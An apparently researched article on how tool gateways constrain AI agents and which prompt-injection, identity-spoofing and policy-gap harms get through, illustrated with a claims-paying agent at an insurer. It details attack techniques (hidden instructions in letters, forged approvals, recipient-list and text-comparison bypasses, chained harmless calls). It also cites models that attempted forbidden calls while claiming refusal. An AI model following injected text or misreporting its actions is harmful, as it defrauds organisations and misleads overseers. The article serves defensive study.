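# Prompt injection, identity spoofing and compliance failures that remain behind a tool gateway

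## What a tool gateway checks and what it takes on trust

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model requests, such as a database search or a payment, and feeds back the results. The actions go through tools, which are ordinary programs with a name and a fixed set of inputs. A tool gateway is software outside the model that sits between the agent and its tools and allows, denies or escalates each request according to fixed rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made such a product generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026), and by April Microsoft had an open-source counterpart in public preview.

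A gateway can block a forbidden action regardless of what led the agent to request it. The residual risk is the harm that remains possible even when the gateway enforces its rules correctly. An attacker's text may have prompted a call that the rules allow, or a call may carry the name of someone who didn't send it. The rules may also differ from the law or from what the organisation has told its staff and customers.

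### From a request to a proposal

Take a health insurer whose agent handles small claims. It works for the claims handlers, the employees who deal with members' post, and it has five tools:

- `read_letter` returns the text of a member's letter.
- `read_record` returns a member's file, with treatments, earlier claims and contact details.
- `pay_claim` takes a claim number and an amount, and pays that amount into the bank account on file.
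- `send_email` takes an address and a text.
- `write_note` adds a note to the case.

The payment software takes the account number from the member's file, so the model never supplies it. The agent may pay claims of up to 500 euros by itself.

A handler signs in and asks the agent to work through the morning's letters. The agent's software passes this request to the model with the list of tools. Many agents get that list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Microsoft's April 2026 post introducing its Agent Governance Toolkit, the model receives each tool's name, description and input format, picks a tool based on its description and constructs the arguments. The agent's software then sends the tool call to the tool's server, which executes it.

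At this point the model has only produced a tool call, which is structured text such as `pay_claim` with claim number 7731 and an amount of 430. The call is a proposal until another program executes it. MCP has no built-in step before execution to check whether this agent may use this tool with these arguments, so a gateway adds one.

Before the model proposes the payment, it reads the handler's request, the member's letter and the member's file as one long text. Language models do not reliably separate commands from data, so the model may follow an instruction written in the letter. Prompt injection is the use of text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in data that the agent reads, such as the letter.

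### How the gateway decides

The decision is a function of five inputs:

decision = *f*(principal, action, resource, arguments, context), with the result allow, deny or escalate.

The principal is the person, organisation or program whose authority the call uses. The action is the tool, and the resource is what the rule protects. The context is anything else the rules may depend on, such as the time of day. The policy is the set of machine-readable rules that defines *f*. The written policy is the set of prose rules in the organisation's manuals and terms of business, which may differ from the machine-readable rules.

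AWS's AgentCore Gateway works this way, with rules written in Cedar, an open-source authorisation language that AWS developed. AWS's *Policy Overview* follows one refund through the system. The gateway receives a token, issued by the sign-in service, that identifies the user, and a tool call that requests a refund of 450 dollars on order 12345. It takes the principal from the token and the action from the name of the tool, and it adds the order number and the amount as arguments. A rule permits refunds for this username when the amount is below 500 dollars, so the gateway allows the call.

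Cedar denies a request if any "forbid" rule matches it, and allows it if no "forbid" rule matches and at least one "permit" rule does. If no rule matches, Cedar denies the request, so a gateway with an empty policy blocks everything. Cedar has no third outcome. For risky operations, AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends a separate workflow that pauses the agent until a person approves, while Microsoft's toolkit offers "require approval" as a result of the policy check itself.

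The insurer's payment rule, in a plain notation with all three outcomes, could look like this:

```
pay_claim(claim, amount)
  allow     if the principal's role is "claims handler" and 0 < amount <= 500
  escalate  if the principal's role is "claims handler" and amount > 500
  deny      in every other case
```

For the proposal to pay 430 euros on claim 7731, the inputs come from different places:

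| Input | Value | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | the handler, with the role "claims handler" | the sign-in token |
| Action | `pay_claim` | the proposal |
| Resource | the insurer's claims gateway | the gateway's own configuration |
| Arguments | claim 7731, 430 euros | the proposal, so in the end the model |
| Context | Tuesday, 9.40 | the system clock |

The resource row follows AgentCore, where the resource is always the gateway itself, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. A rule can refer to a particular claim or member only as an argument.

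The last column matters most. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction between the token, whose contents the model cannot alter, and the arguments, which the model writes. A rule can keep the amount at or below 500. But its inputs don't include the treatment, the invoice, the letter or the reason for the call, so it can't check whether 430 is the correct amount or why the call was made.

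Plain Cedar evaluates each request alone, so the same request always gets the same answer, whatever the agent did before. In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can take earlier calls into account. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives two examples, requiring an approval first and capping a running total. These rules still depend on trust in the caller, who supplies the identifier of the session the history belongs to. AWS's *Temporal policies* notes that a new session starts a new count. Dogwood rules can also use a score for suspected prompt attacks, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, but this score is an estimate about the text, unlike a name in a token.

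### The reference monitor, and the case for a gateway

The design is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a component that mediates every access by a person or program to the information in a computer. No access may bypass it, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be simple enough for someone to verify that it works. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) called the first requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Its design principles also include an earlier form of Cedar's default, that access should depend on a permission rather than the absence of a ban.

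The advantage of applying this to an agent is that the decision does not depend on the model's good behaviour. If instructions in a letter completely control the insurer's model and it proposes a payment of 50,000 euros, the rule escalates the proposal, just as it would if the model had misread a decimal point. This holds however persuasive the letter was and however well the developer trained the model to resist. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language and a monitor for agent permissions, aims to block calls that violate the installed policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately. This is possible because, as AWS also stresses, a language model can only emit text, and other software has to act on that text to move money or delete a file.

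The alternative is to write the rules into the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. Microsoft tested this internally with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and reports violations in 26.67% of the adversarial scenarios. Microsoft wrote the test and offers the remedy, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But even if a rule against large payments failed only 1% of the time, it would offer little protection against someone who can send a hundred letters.

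A gateway has other advantages over checks scattered through each tool's code. Its rules sit in one place, where an auditor can read them. AgentCore also removes any tool that the policy would always deny from the agent's list, so the model never sees it. And because Cedar rules translate into logical formulas, software can prove statements about all possible requests, such as that a rule change permits no new ones. In December 2026 AWS extended this with a preview service, Greenlight. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and logs, automated reasoning checks them for conflicts with one another, and the service deploys the rules that people approve to AgentCore Gateway, as Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reported.

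### A test of one gateway

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a gateway called Aegis and measures how well its checks work and how much overhead they add. Aegis hooks into the libraries an agent uses to communicate with its model, and suspends each tool call before execution. It extracts all text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as fragments of malicious database commands or the paths of password files. It then applies the organisation's own rules and either allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for up to five minutes for a human to review.

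Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis with 48 attacks derived from published attack techniques and earlier benchmarks, and it blocked all of them. It also raised false alarms on 6 of 500 benign calls (1.2%), all of them database queries with an "or" condition that resembled an attack. The median delay over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the second or more that a model typically takes to respond.

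The delay and false alarm results show that a gateway can check every call without slowing or obstructing the agent much, at least for workloads like the one in the test. The 48 out of 48 is harder to interpret, because Yuan and colleagues chose the attacks themselves from the known categories that the patterns cover. They acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Even if the attacks were a random sample, a gateway that misses 6% of attacks would still stop 48 in a row about one time in twenty. Real attackers look for whatever the patterns miss rather than sampling at random. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, makes the general point that benchmarks of known attacks cannot show that no attack succeeds. He also cautions that a monitor that denies every call trivially passes his security criterion, so someone has to check separately that the agent still gets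 its work done.

A larger suite of the same kind would also leave one limit in place, because the patterns look for arguments that are suspicious in themselves. A claim number and the figure 430 contain no database command or password file. If a dishonest letter caused that payment, the evidence of the attack is in the letter, not in the call arguments that Aegis examines.

### The guarantee and its premises

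It helps to write down what an organisation wants to conclude from having a gateway and what assumptions that conclusion depends on.

1. Every call that reaches a tool has passed the gateway.
2. The principal named in the call is the real one.
3. The call is what that principal wanted.
4. The policy says what it should.

If all four premises hold and the gateway's software is sound, every call that reaches a tool is one that a real and entitled principal wanted and that the organisation and the law permit. The gateway by itself ensures only that the calls passing through it satisfy the policy. The rest depends on the premises, and each of them can fail at the insurer.

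- If the payment system also accepts requests directly from the agent's server, the agent can pay out 5,000 euros without any rule applying.
- If a thief has copied a handler's sign-in token, the thief can have 450 euros paid on a claim, because the token carries the right role.
- If a letter contains a hidden instruction to pay 480 euros for a treatment that never took place, the agent may propose the payment, and the rule allows it.
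- If the written policy demands a second signature on dental claims and nobody has turned that into a rule, the gateway lets the agent pay dental claims like all others.

The bypass needs attention, but engineers can close it when they set up the system, for example by making the gateway the only program that holds the tools' passwords. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims complete mediation for its monitor only when the deployment leaves no other path to the tools. Yuan and colleagues' threat model excludes calls made outside the libraries that Aegis hooks into. AWS likewise limits its promise to traffic that goes through the gateway.

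The other failures remain even when mediation is perfect. *Agenra* states that the monitor cannot enforce a missing rule. A rule can also be slightly wrong. In the sample in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the requirement is "$500 or less" but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. Proof does not remove the dependence on correct rules. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, a Czech report on Greenlight, AWS's Bice says that a proof holds only for the policies and the system that the organisation has specified and modelled.

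The principal's intent is the most difficult of the four, because there is often no record of it that software could check. The handler asked for the morning's letters to be dealt with but did not list in advance which claims were genuine. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor that can hold an action back before releasing it, argues that without such a record, a monitor limited to yes or no must err by either refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks.

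Computer security has called this failure the confused deputy problem since 1988. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the term to Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler there, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing data.

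Nothing had bypassed the check, and Hardy insists that the code that produced the output was correct when it was written. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence for the directory, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability to write to the billing file, which the user did not have.

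Like the compiler, the claims agent holds authority that some of the people whose text it reads do not have, in this case the handler's authority to pay. When an instruction hidden in a letter leads the agent to propose a payment of 480 euros on claim 7731, the gateway receives the same tool name, claim number, amount and handler's name as it would for an honest claim.

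## How injected instructions cause harm through calls the rules allow

The payment of 480 euros for a treatment that never took place starts with indirect prompt injection: an outsider put text where the model would read it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of how agents disclose data through tool calls, lists emails, web pages, records and tool output as other carriers of such text. It contrasts this with direct prompt injection, in which the attacker instructs the model directly, for example in a user message.

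*AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence against both, writes the difference as a formula. Slightly simplified, the agent's next tool call is

*T* = *A*(*S*, *U*, *H*, *C*)

where *S* stands for the developer's standing instructions, *U* for the user's request, *H* for the history of the session and *C* for content from outside. Direct injection adds the attacker's text to *U*. Indirect injection adds it to *C* and leaves the user's request as it was. At the insurer, a direct attack would require access to a handler's session, while anyone who can post a letter can attempt an indirect one.

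The model doesn't keep the four inputs separate the way the formula does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources.

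### Reading, proposing and executing

An injection causes a harmful payment only if the model reads the injected text and proposes the payment, and the payment software then executes it. A model can read a hidden instruction and still carry on with the handler's task. The gateway acts only between the proposal and the execution. It has no effect on what the model reads, and apparently little on what the model proposes.

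Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested the last point with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models mock tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and had simulated users ask for data that the rules put off limits. They ran each request with no checks, with checks that only logged violations, and with checks that blocked them. Blocking reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. These were direct attacks from the user, and instructions injected through a letter may work differently. Still, the result gives no reason to expect a model to be more careful behind a gateway. If an attacker wants something that the rules allow, the gateway adds no protection beyond the model's own resistance.

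An allowed but harmful call is a tool call that satisfies every policy rule but still serves the attacker or harms someone. The agent can also do harm by omitting a call or by telling its user something false.

### Harm inside a single call

*CounterSteer* (2026), which presents another defence against indirect injection, distinguishes tool hijacking from parameter manipulation. In a hijack, the attacker makes the agent call a tool of the attacker's choice. In parameter manipulation, the agent calls the correct tool, but the attacker has determined the content of an argument. A gateway can sometimes block a hijack, because the task or role may not permit that tool. Parameter manipulation is harder to block, particularly when the argument is free text.

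Suppose a letter leads the agent to call `write_note` and record that a colleague has confirmed the original invoice by telephone. Writing notes is part of the agent's job, and a rule can check the case number and the length of the note but not whether the telephone call took place. The damage comes later, when a handler, or the agent in a new session, reads the stranger's claim as an entry in the insurer's own file. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which an agent copies a forged approval from an untrusted document into stored history and a later task treats it as authority.

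Emails have a similar weakness. The insurer may restrict `send_email` to addresses in its members' files, which prevents the agent from mailing records to strangers. But a member can forward a clinic's invoice without knowing that someone has hidden instructions in it. The agent may follow them and reply with a link to a fake copy of the insurer's sign-in page. The rule allows this reply because the member's address is on file, and the member has more reason to trust the link because the email comes from the insurer's real address. Also limiting links to the insurer's own websites would help, but it wouldn't catch a false telephone number.

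An attacker may also only need the system to make the wrong choice among permitted options. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, illustrates the NCSC's warning with a recruitment system that reads CVs, in which hidden text could get a candidate approved for interview. A rule against approving candidates would make no sense, because that is the system's purpose. At the insurer, a member's contract might cover 180 euros of a treatment, and an instruction in the letter might raise the payment to 480. The payment rule accepts both amounts, although it limits the loss to 500 euros per call.

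A rule checks the form of a call, but the harm in each of these examples depends on what the call means. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) gives some indication of how much this matters. Its gateway combines fixed checks with a language model that rates each call as safe or dangerous. On 101 test requests, 37 of them dangerous, the complete gateway reached an F1 score of 0.789 out of a possible 1. This score combines the share of dangerous calls caught with the share of alarms that were justified. Without the language model, it fell to 0.357. The test is small, and a company that knows its own tools could write better rules than Son's general ones. Adding the language model also has a drawback, because part of the decision then rests on the model's estimate.

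### Harm without a call

The gateway rules only on calls the agent proposes, so it can't catch the agent failing to propose one. Suppose the agent normally writes a note when an invoice resembles an earlier one. A hidden instruction may lead it to treat the invoice as already checked and leave out the note, so no handler takes a second look. Or an instruction in one letter may lead it to treat the rest of the morning's post as finished, so honest members would wait for their money and the gateway's log would show only that the agent proposed few calls that morning.

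Rules that take earlier calls into account, such as those AWS's Dogwood makes possible, help with some omissions. The insurer could have the gateway deny any payment that wasn't preceded by a note. But the gateway checks this rule only when the agent proposes a payment. If the agent omits the payment itself, or the warning that should have followed it, there is no later call for the gateway to deny.

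The agent can also do harm by giving its user a false answer. In an early demonstration that involved no tool call, researchers used indirect injection to make Bing's chatbot deny that Albert Einstein had won the Nobel Prize, according to SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* (2024). A false answer about a payment can cause a financial loss. When the agent proposes a payment of 3,000 euros, the gateway escalates it to a handler, who may ask the agent whether the invoice matches the member's file. If the attacker's text in the letter has led the agent to say yes, the handler may rely on that answer and approve the payment in good faith, even though the gateway has followed its rule.

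The agent's account of its own actions deserves similar caution. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 cases in which a model refused the request in its closing text but had attempted the forbidden call, even though its prompt told it to verify authorisation first. A handler should therefore use the gateway's log rather than the agent's summary to determine which calls the agent made.

### Permitted reads, and what NetInjectBench measured

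Reading can cause harm too, though it's easy to overlook this and write strict rules only for payments and changes. The insurer's handlers may open any member's file, so the agent may too. An instruction in one member's letter can then lead the agent to open a file unrelated to the claim. The gateway allows the call, and another person's diagnoses enter the model's input, from where they can reach a note, an email or an answer. Zhang and colleagues write that permission to read a value does not establish permission to transmit it.

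Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, measured what happens when rules cover changes and leave out reads. Their benchmark simulates an agent that helps to run a company's computer network. The agent reads tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages, and has six mock tools. Three of them read ordinary information, one reads a map of the internal network, one opens an incident ticket and one changes the network's configuration. The 130 scenarios comprise:

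- 40 ordinary tasks without an attack,
- 40 weak attacks, with open commands in the text the agent reads,
- 40 strong attacks, with false approvals, invented emergencies or orders attributed to a vendor or security team,
- 10 configuration changes that someone has properly approved.

Three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) each chose one tool call per scenario, for a total of 240 attack cases. Without a defence, 198 of these cases ended in an unsafe action, of which 186 were unapproved configuration changes and 12 were reads of the network map.

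Shayoni and colleagues then compared two kinds of gate. The "static allowlist" always blocks the configuration tool and allows every other call. The "policy gate" allows a configuration change only if the company's records contain an approval for this tool, this device, this exact change and the current time window. The attacker can write anything in a ticket but can't alter the approval records. The policy gate also restricts reads of the map. When it blocks a call, it substitutes a harmless action, such as fetching logs.

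| Outcome | No defence | Static allowlist | Policy gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions in all 240 attack cases | 82.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Unsafe actions in the 12 cases aimed at the network map | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Approved changes carried out, out of 30 cases | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The static allowlist did well in the first row only because few attacks targeted the map. Against those that did, it was no better than no defence. Blocking the map as well would have stopped those 12 reads, but also every legitimate use of the map, just as the list already stopped every approved change. A rule based only on a tool's name must either allow harmful calls to that tool or block legitimate ones too.

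The policy gate's rate was zero across 240 cases, but Shayoni and colleagues calculate that the true rate could be as high as 1.58% at 95% confidence. Their formula gives about 24% for the 12 reads alone. These intervals are not very informative, because the gate is deterministic and no attack scenario contained a valid approval. The result confirms that the gate's logic works as intended when the records are correct.

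Whether this approach works for the claims agent depends on the tool. For `read_record`, the insurer can use it to allow access only to the file of the member whose letter the agent is working on. The insurer can't apply it directly to `pay_claim`. In network operations, the gate can compare a proposed change with the exact change someone approved beforehand. A new claim, however, comes with no record of the correct amount, because working out that amount is the task the handler gave the agent.

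The benchmark also leaves out much of the harm described above. It counts unsafe tool actions, and Shayoni and colleagues acknowledge that this misses misleading explanations and delayed escalations. Opening a ticket counts as a safe action, so the benchmark would probably miss a false statement inside the ticket. The 82.5% applies to three small models choosing a single action, and shouldn't serve as an estimate for the large models that companies now use.

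### False claims and persuasive letters

A letter can cause a wrong payment without containing an injection. Suppose a member claims that a dentist treated him on 4 May and encloses a forged invoice. This is fraud, but the letter contains no instructions that conflict with the handler's. The agent decides the claim from the papers, as the handler asked, and an employee with the same papers might also have paid it. If the member had merely confused two dates, or if the model had read 43 euros as 430, the wrong payment would be an ordinary error.

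A persuasive letter is harder to classify. A member may describe her pain, cite a clause of her contract and ask for full payment. Grammatically, "please pay" is an instruction, but members are entitled to ask, and the handler wants the agent to consider their requests. As long as the model weighs her arguments against the contract, an undeserved payment is an error of judgement, or the result of fraud if she knew her facts were false. The letter becomes an injection when its text replaces the handler's task, for instance with a command for any software reading it to skip the contract and record the claim as approved. One test is whether a conscientious employee would treat the text as a reason to pay, as they might with the clause but not with a command addressed to software.

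A false statement that the claims department has already approved the payment is a borderline case of injection. Like the forged invoice, it misstates a fact, but the fact concerns authority, and a model that believes it may stop checking the claim. Shayoni and colleagues count such statements as injections. In their test without a defence, the strong attacks, which relied on this kind of false authority, succeeded in 97.5% of cases, compared with 67.5% for open commands. *LivePI* (2026), another benchmark, includes an email attack that presents the attacker's goal as an approved workflow. A filter trained to find suspicious commands could easily miss both kinds of attack, because businesses send genuine messages like these every day.

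A forged invoice, a moving appeal, a hidden command and a misread figure can all lead the model to propose the same call, so the gateway treats them alike. The boundary between them depends on how the model used the text, which an outsider often can't establish.

The classification matters more when the insurer chooses a remedy. A filter for injected commands would miss a forged invoice because the invoice contains no such command. Asking the dentist to confirm the treatment would expose the forgery, and it would also stop a hidden command from causing payment for a treatment that never happened.

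### Calls that do harm only together

Some attacks cause harm through a series of calls that are each allowed. Opening another member's file is permitted, and so is emailing the member who wrote the letter, but together the two calls can disclose one person's diagnoses to another. Ten payments of 450 euros on ten claims each satisfy the payment rule, but together they cost the insurer 4,500 euros. In a system maintenance example from Zhang and colleagues, a manual contains instructions for an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a local file and enter it in a public directory of internet addresses. Both steps are routine, but the value is a secret credential for the server, and outsiders can read it once it is in the directory.

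*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues at AWS and the University of California, Berkeley, September 2025) builds such sequences automatically. A language model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last must be harmless. The system runs the chain in a test environment and repairs any call that fails. It then writes innocent-sounding user requests that lead up to each call, and tries for up to three turns to persuade the agent under test to make the last one. In one chain, the user asks the agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and then to clear out all archives, which destroys the only remaining copy.

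Li and colleagues generated 483 cases and tested them on agents using eight models. On average, 80% succeeded on the first attempt and 91.2% within three attempts. The three-attempt rate was above 90% for seven of the eight models. Fewer than 4% of responses were clear refusals.

This is strong evidence that those models judged requests one at a time, but weaker evidence about injection behind a gateway. The attacker in STAC is the user, so the attack is direct, and Li and colleagues leave the indirect version to future work. The attacker also knew all the tools and data in the main test, and the early steps of each chain were in the conversation history when the tested agent took over. Full chains succeeded in 95.1% of 390 cases, but the final request alone still succeeded in 72.8% of the same cases, so the earlier steps added about 22 percentage points.

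In a smaller test with real file and browser tools, the attacker could see only the tool descriptions. Full chains succeeded in 35.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for attacks the system improvised. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, was the agent in that test and the judge throughout. The rates for full knowledge and for real tools are not estimates for current models, though the test with real tools is closer to an outsider's position.

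Li and colleagues tested only defences that added text to the prompt. The one that worked best on the first attempt told the agent to weigh harms and benefits before each call. It reduced first-attempt attack success against GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third attempt success was back at 86.7%. Attackers who knew the exact wording of a defence succeeded less often than those who didn't, by 7 to 10 percentage points, because they tried to argue around the defence instead of building up gradually, which gave the agent something to refuse.

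Later work studies conditions closer to those behind a gateway. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec, a system that checks individual tool calls against hand-written rules, misses attacks of this kind because each call can satisfy its rule. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) concludes that a defence must consider the whole session so far before the next consequential action. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on the combined effect of an agent's actions among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. A running total, of the kind Dogwood supports, could stop the ten payments, but it would not help with the file and the email, where the harm comes from data moving from one call to the next.

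AGATE, the gate that Zhang and colleagues built, tracks that movement. It records fragments of the text the agent has read, along with their source, and checks whether they reappear in a call that sends data across a protected boundary. It checks these calls even when the agent has permission to use the sending tool. At the insurer, such a gate could recognise a sentence from one member's file in an email to another member.

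A check that compares text would match many sentences that belong in a reply, since a reply about a claim has to mention the claim. AGATE denied at least one action in 6 of the 11 harmless file-processing tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested. It also let an attack through when the agent rewrote the data before sending it, because its check compares text and can miss a diagnosis that has been reworded.

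## Stricter rules and human approval: how much injection still gets through

The insurer's payment rule checks only the handler's role and the amount, so an attacker can still misuse payments in many ways. A stricter rule could tie each call to the letter the agent is working on, and a person could approve the calls that no rule can check. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested four grades of rule against the same injection attacks, using two small language models and simulated human approval.

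### Four grades of rule

The loosest grade is a list of allowed tools. The gateway accepts every call to the claims agent's five tools and denies everything else, such as a call to change a member's bank account. A payment of 50,000 euros passes because `pay_claim` is on the list.

Simple argument checks also test the values in the call. The insurer might require an amount of at most 500 euros and a recipient field that contains the member's email address. An attacker can get around such checks by writing a forbidden value in an unexpected form. If the email tool accepts several recipients, `member@example.org, thief@example.net` contains the member's address and passes. If the gateway compares amounts as text, "4800" sorts before "500", so a payment of 4,800 euros passes too.

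Hardened argument checks convert each value to a standard form before comparing it. The gateway turns the amount into a number, splits the recipient field into separate addresses and compares each address with the file. This blocks tricks that rely on how a value is written, but the agent can still open the file of a member who has nothing to do with the letter, or pay 480 euros on that member's claim.

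Task-bound permissions allow only the tool calls and arguments needed for the user's current request. While the agent works on the letter about claim 7731, it may pay only on that claim, open only that member's file and write only to that member. Aljumaily and colleagues combined these permissions with a rule on where confidential data may go. At the insurer, once the agent has opened a member's medical file, such a rule could stop it from emailing anyone except that member.

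They wrote each grade as working code and tested it against 33 variants of attack calls, all of which would have succeeded without a defence. The variants included recipient lists, web addresses that resemble permitted ones, and file paths that lead out of a permitted folder. The list of tools let through 27 variants, the simple checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound permissions 1.

In the simulation, hardening the checks helped only against attackers who varied the notation. Over up to 25 attempts, such an attacker beat the simple checks in 85% of cases and the hardened ones in 31%.

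The finding that only one variant passed the task-bound permissions is optimistic, because Aljumaily and colleagues gave the gateway exactly the permissions that their scoring program counted as authorised. The gateway could therefore hardly allow anything that the program would count as unauthorised. The test shows what perfect permissions achieve, but a company would still need a way to determine them for every request.

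### Where task-bound permissions come from

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, derive the permissions from the user's request. Their gateway turns each request into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the request justifies. Suppose a handler has already checked a claim and asks the agent to pay 180 euros on it and inform the member. In a plain notation, the certificate could look like this:

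```
request      "Pay 180 euros on claim 7731 and tell the member."
principal    the signed-in handler, in this session
tools        pay_claim, send_email
bounds       claim 7731 only; amount <= 180; recipient = member on claim 7731
mode         execute
expires      in 15 minutes
```

A set of rules or a language model may draft the certificate, but only from the user's authenticated message and trusted data about the request, not from attachments, web pages, tool results or the agent's own earlier text. The gateway then shows the model only the tools that the certificate covers. When the model proposes a call, the gateway compares the tool, the arguments and the expected effect with the certificate. Because the request was for 180 euros, the gateway denies a payment of 480 or asks the handler to clarify.

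A call must satisfy both the certificate and the ordinary policy, so even a completely wrong certificate can't permit something the policy forbids. Zhu and Wang distinguish this guarantee from a stronger one, that every executed call stays within what the user asked for. The stronger guarantee holds only if the certificate is no broader than the request and the estimate of the call's effect is no smaller than the real effect.

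Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one she picks, the first certificate covers only reading. The gateway issues a second one for the deletion after she chooses a record.

A handler's request to "work through the morning's letters" is a harder case because it doesn't specify a claim or an amount. The insurer could issue a separate certificate for each letter and take the claim number from its own post register, which would keep the agent away from other members' files and claims. But no certificate can include the correct amount of a new claim, so an injected payment of 480 euros on the right claim still fits the certificate.

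Zhu and Wang first tested certificates that they had written themselves, on 176 synthetic tasks. They counted a failure when the model could see a high-risk tool that the request didn't justify, or when the gateway accepted an action outside the request. Adding the certificates cut the failure rate from 100% with the ordinary policy alone to zero. The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the ordinary gateway also executed no unsafe actions; it turned risky changes into drafts for a person to review. One drawback of the certificates was that the gateway asked for clarification on 14% of the harmless tasks.

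In another 306 trials, language models helped produce the certificates and planned the calls. The gateway again executed nothing unsafe, but depending on the model, it accepted drafts that went beyond the user's request in 9% to 27% of the tasks with an attack or a mismatch. Tighter certificates removed these drafts but also substantially reduced the useful work done. Without tighter certificates, a reviewer has to notice when a draft exceeds the request.

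### What passed with real models

Aljumaily and colleagues tested the four grades with real models on 13 tasks, using 12 mock tools. Five of the tools read emails, files, web pages and databases, and seven take actions, such as sending an email or changing the setting of an industrial machine. In each task, the agent reads content that contains an injected instruction. The agents used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, models with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. For each combination of model and defence, they ran 156 attack episodes, 12 per task. The attacks were static, meaning their wording didn't adapt to the defence.

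| Gateway rules | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: executed | 7B: proposed | 7B: executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| List of tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

The "proposed" columns give the share of episodes in which the model requested the attacker's tool call, and the "executed" columns give the share in which the attacker achieved the goal. The rules had little effect on what the models proposed, as Cartagena and Teixeira also found for direct attacks, but a large effect on what the tools executed. Hardening made no difference here because the models copied the attacker's values exactly as written.

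Task-bound permissions didn't reduce useful work. The larger model completed 99% of 78 harmless episodes with and without them. The smaller model improved from 50% to 71%, because the gateway also blocked unauthorised calls that the model made by mistake. These figures assume correct permissions for every task, so they don't measure the useful work lost when a certificate is too narrow.

All the attacks that got past the task-bound permissions were in one task, in which the agent writes a report on a pressure reading. The injected text led the agent to falsely describe the pressure as normal. The user had asked for the report, so the permissions allowed both the tool and the file. With the larger model, this attack succeeded in all 12 of its episodes, or 7.7% of the 156 episodes across all 13 tasks. With the smaller model, it succeeded twice, or 1.3% of 156 episodes.

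This pattern determines what an attacker gains from trying again. If a defence fails independently with probability *p* at each attempt, the probability that it fails at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Because *p* varies between tasks, the formula for repeated attempts has to be applied to each task before averaging. For the larger model, *p* was 1 in the pressure task and 0 in the others, so the average stays at one in 13 (7.7%) however often the attacker tries. For the smaller model, *p* was about 1/6 in the pressure task, so repetition raises the average, but never above one in 13. Applying the formula directly to the 7.7% average would overstate the attacker's chance of success as 55% within ten attempts and 86% within 25.

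Attackers also don't pick tasks at random. Against the larger model, attempts to produce a false pressure report succeeded every time, while attempts to change a configuration never did. The 7.7% reflects the mix of tasks that Aljumaily and colleagues happened to write, so it isn't a reliable estimate for the insurer. Much of the claims agent's work resembles the pressure report, because the permission leaves the content of the decision to the model.

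### Guardrails against the same attacks

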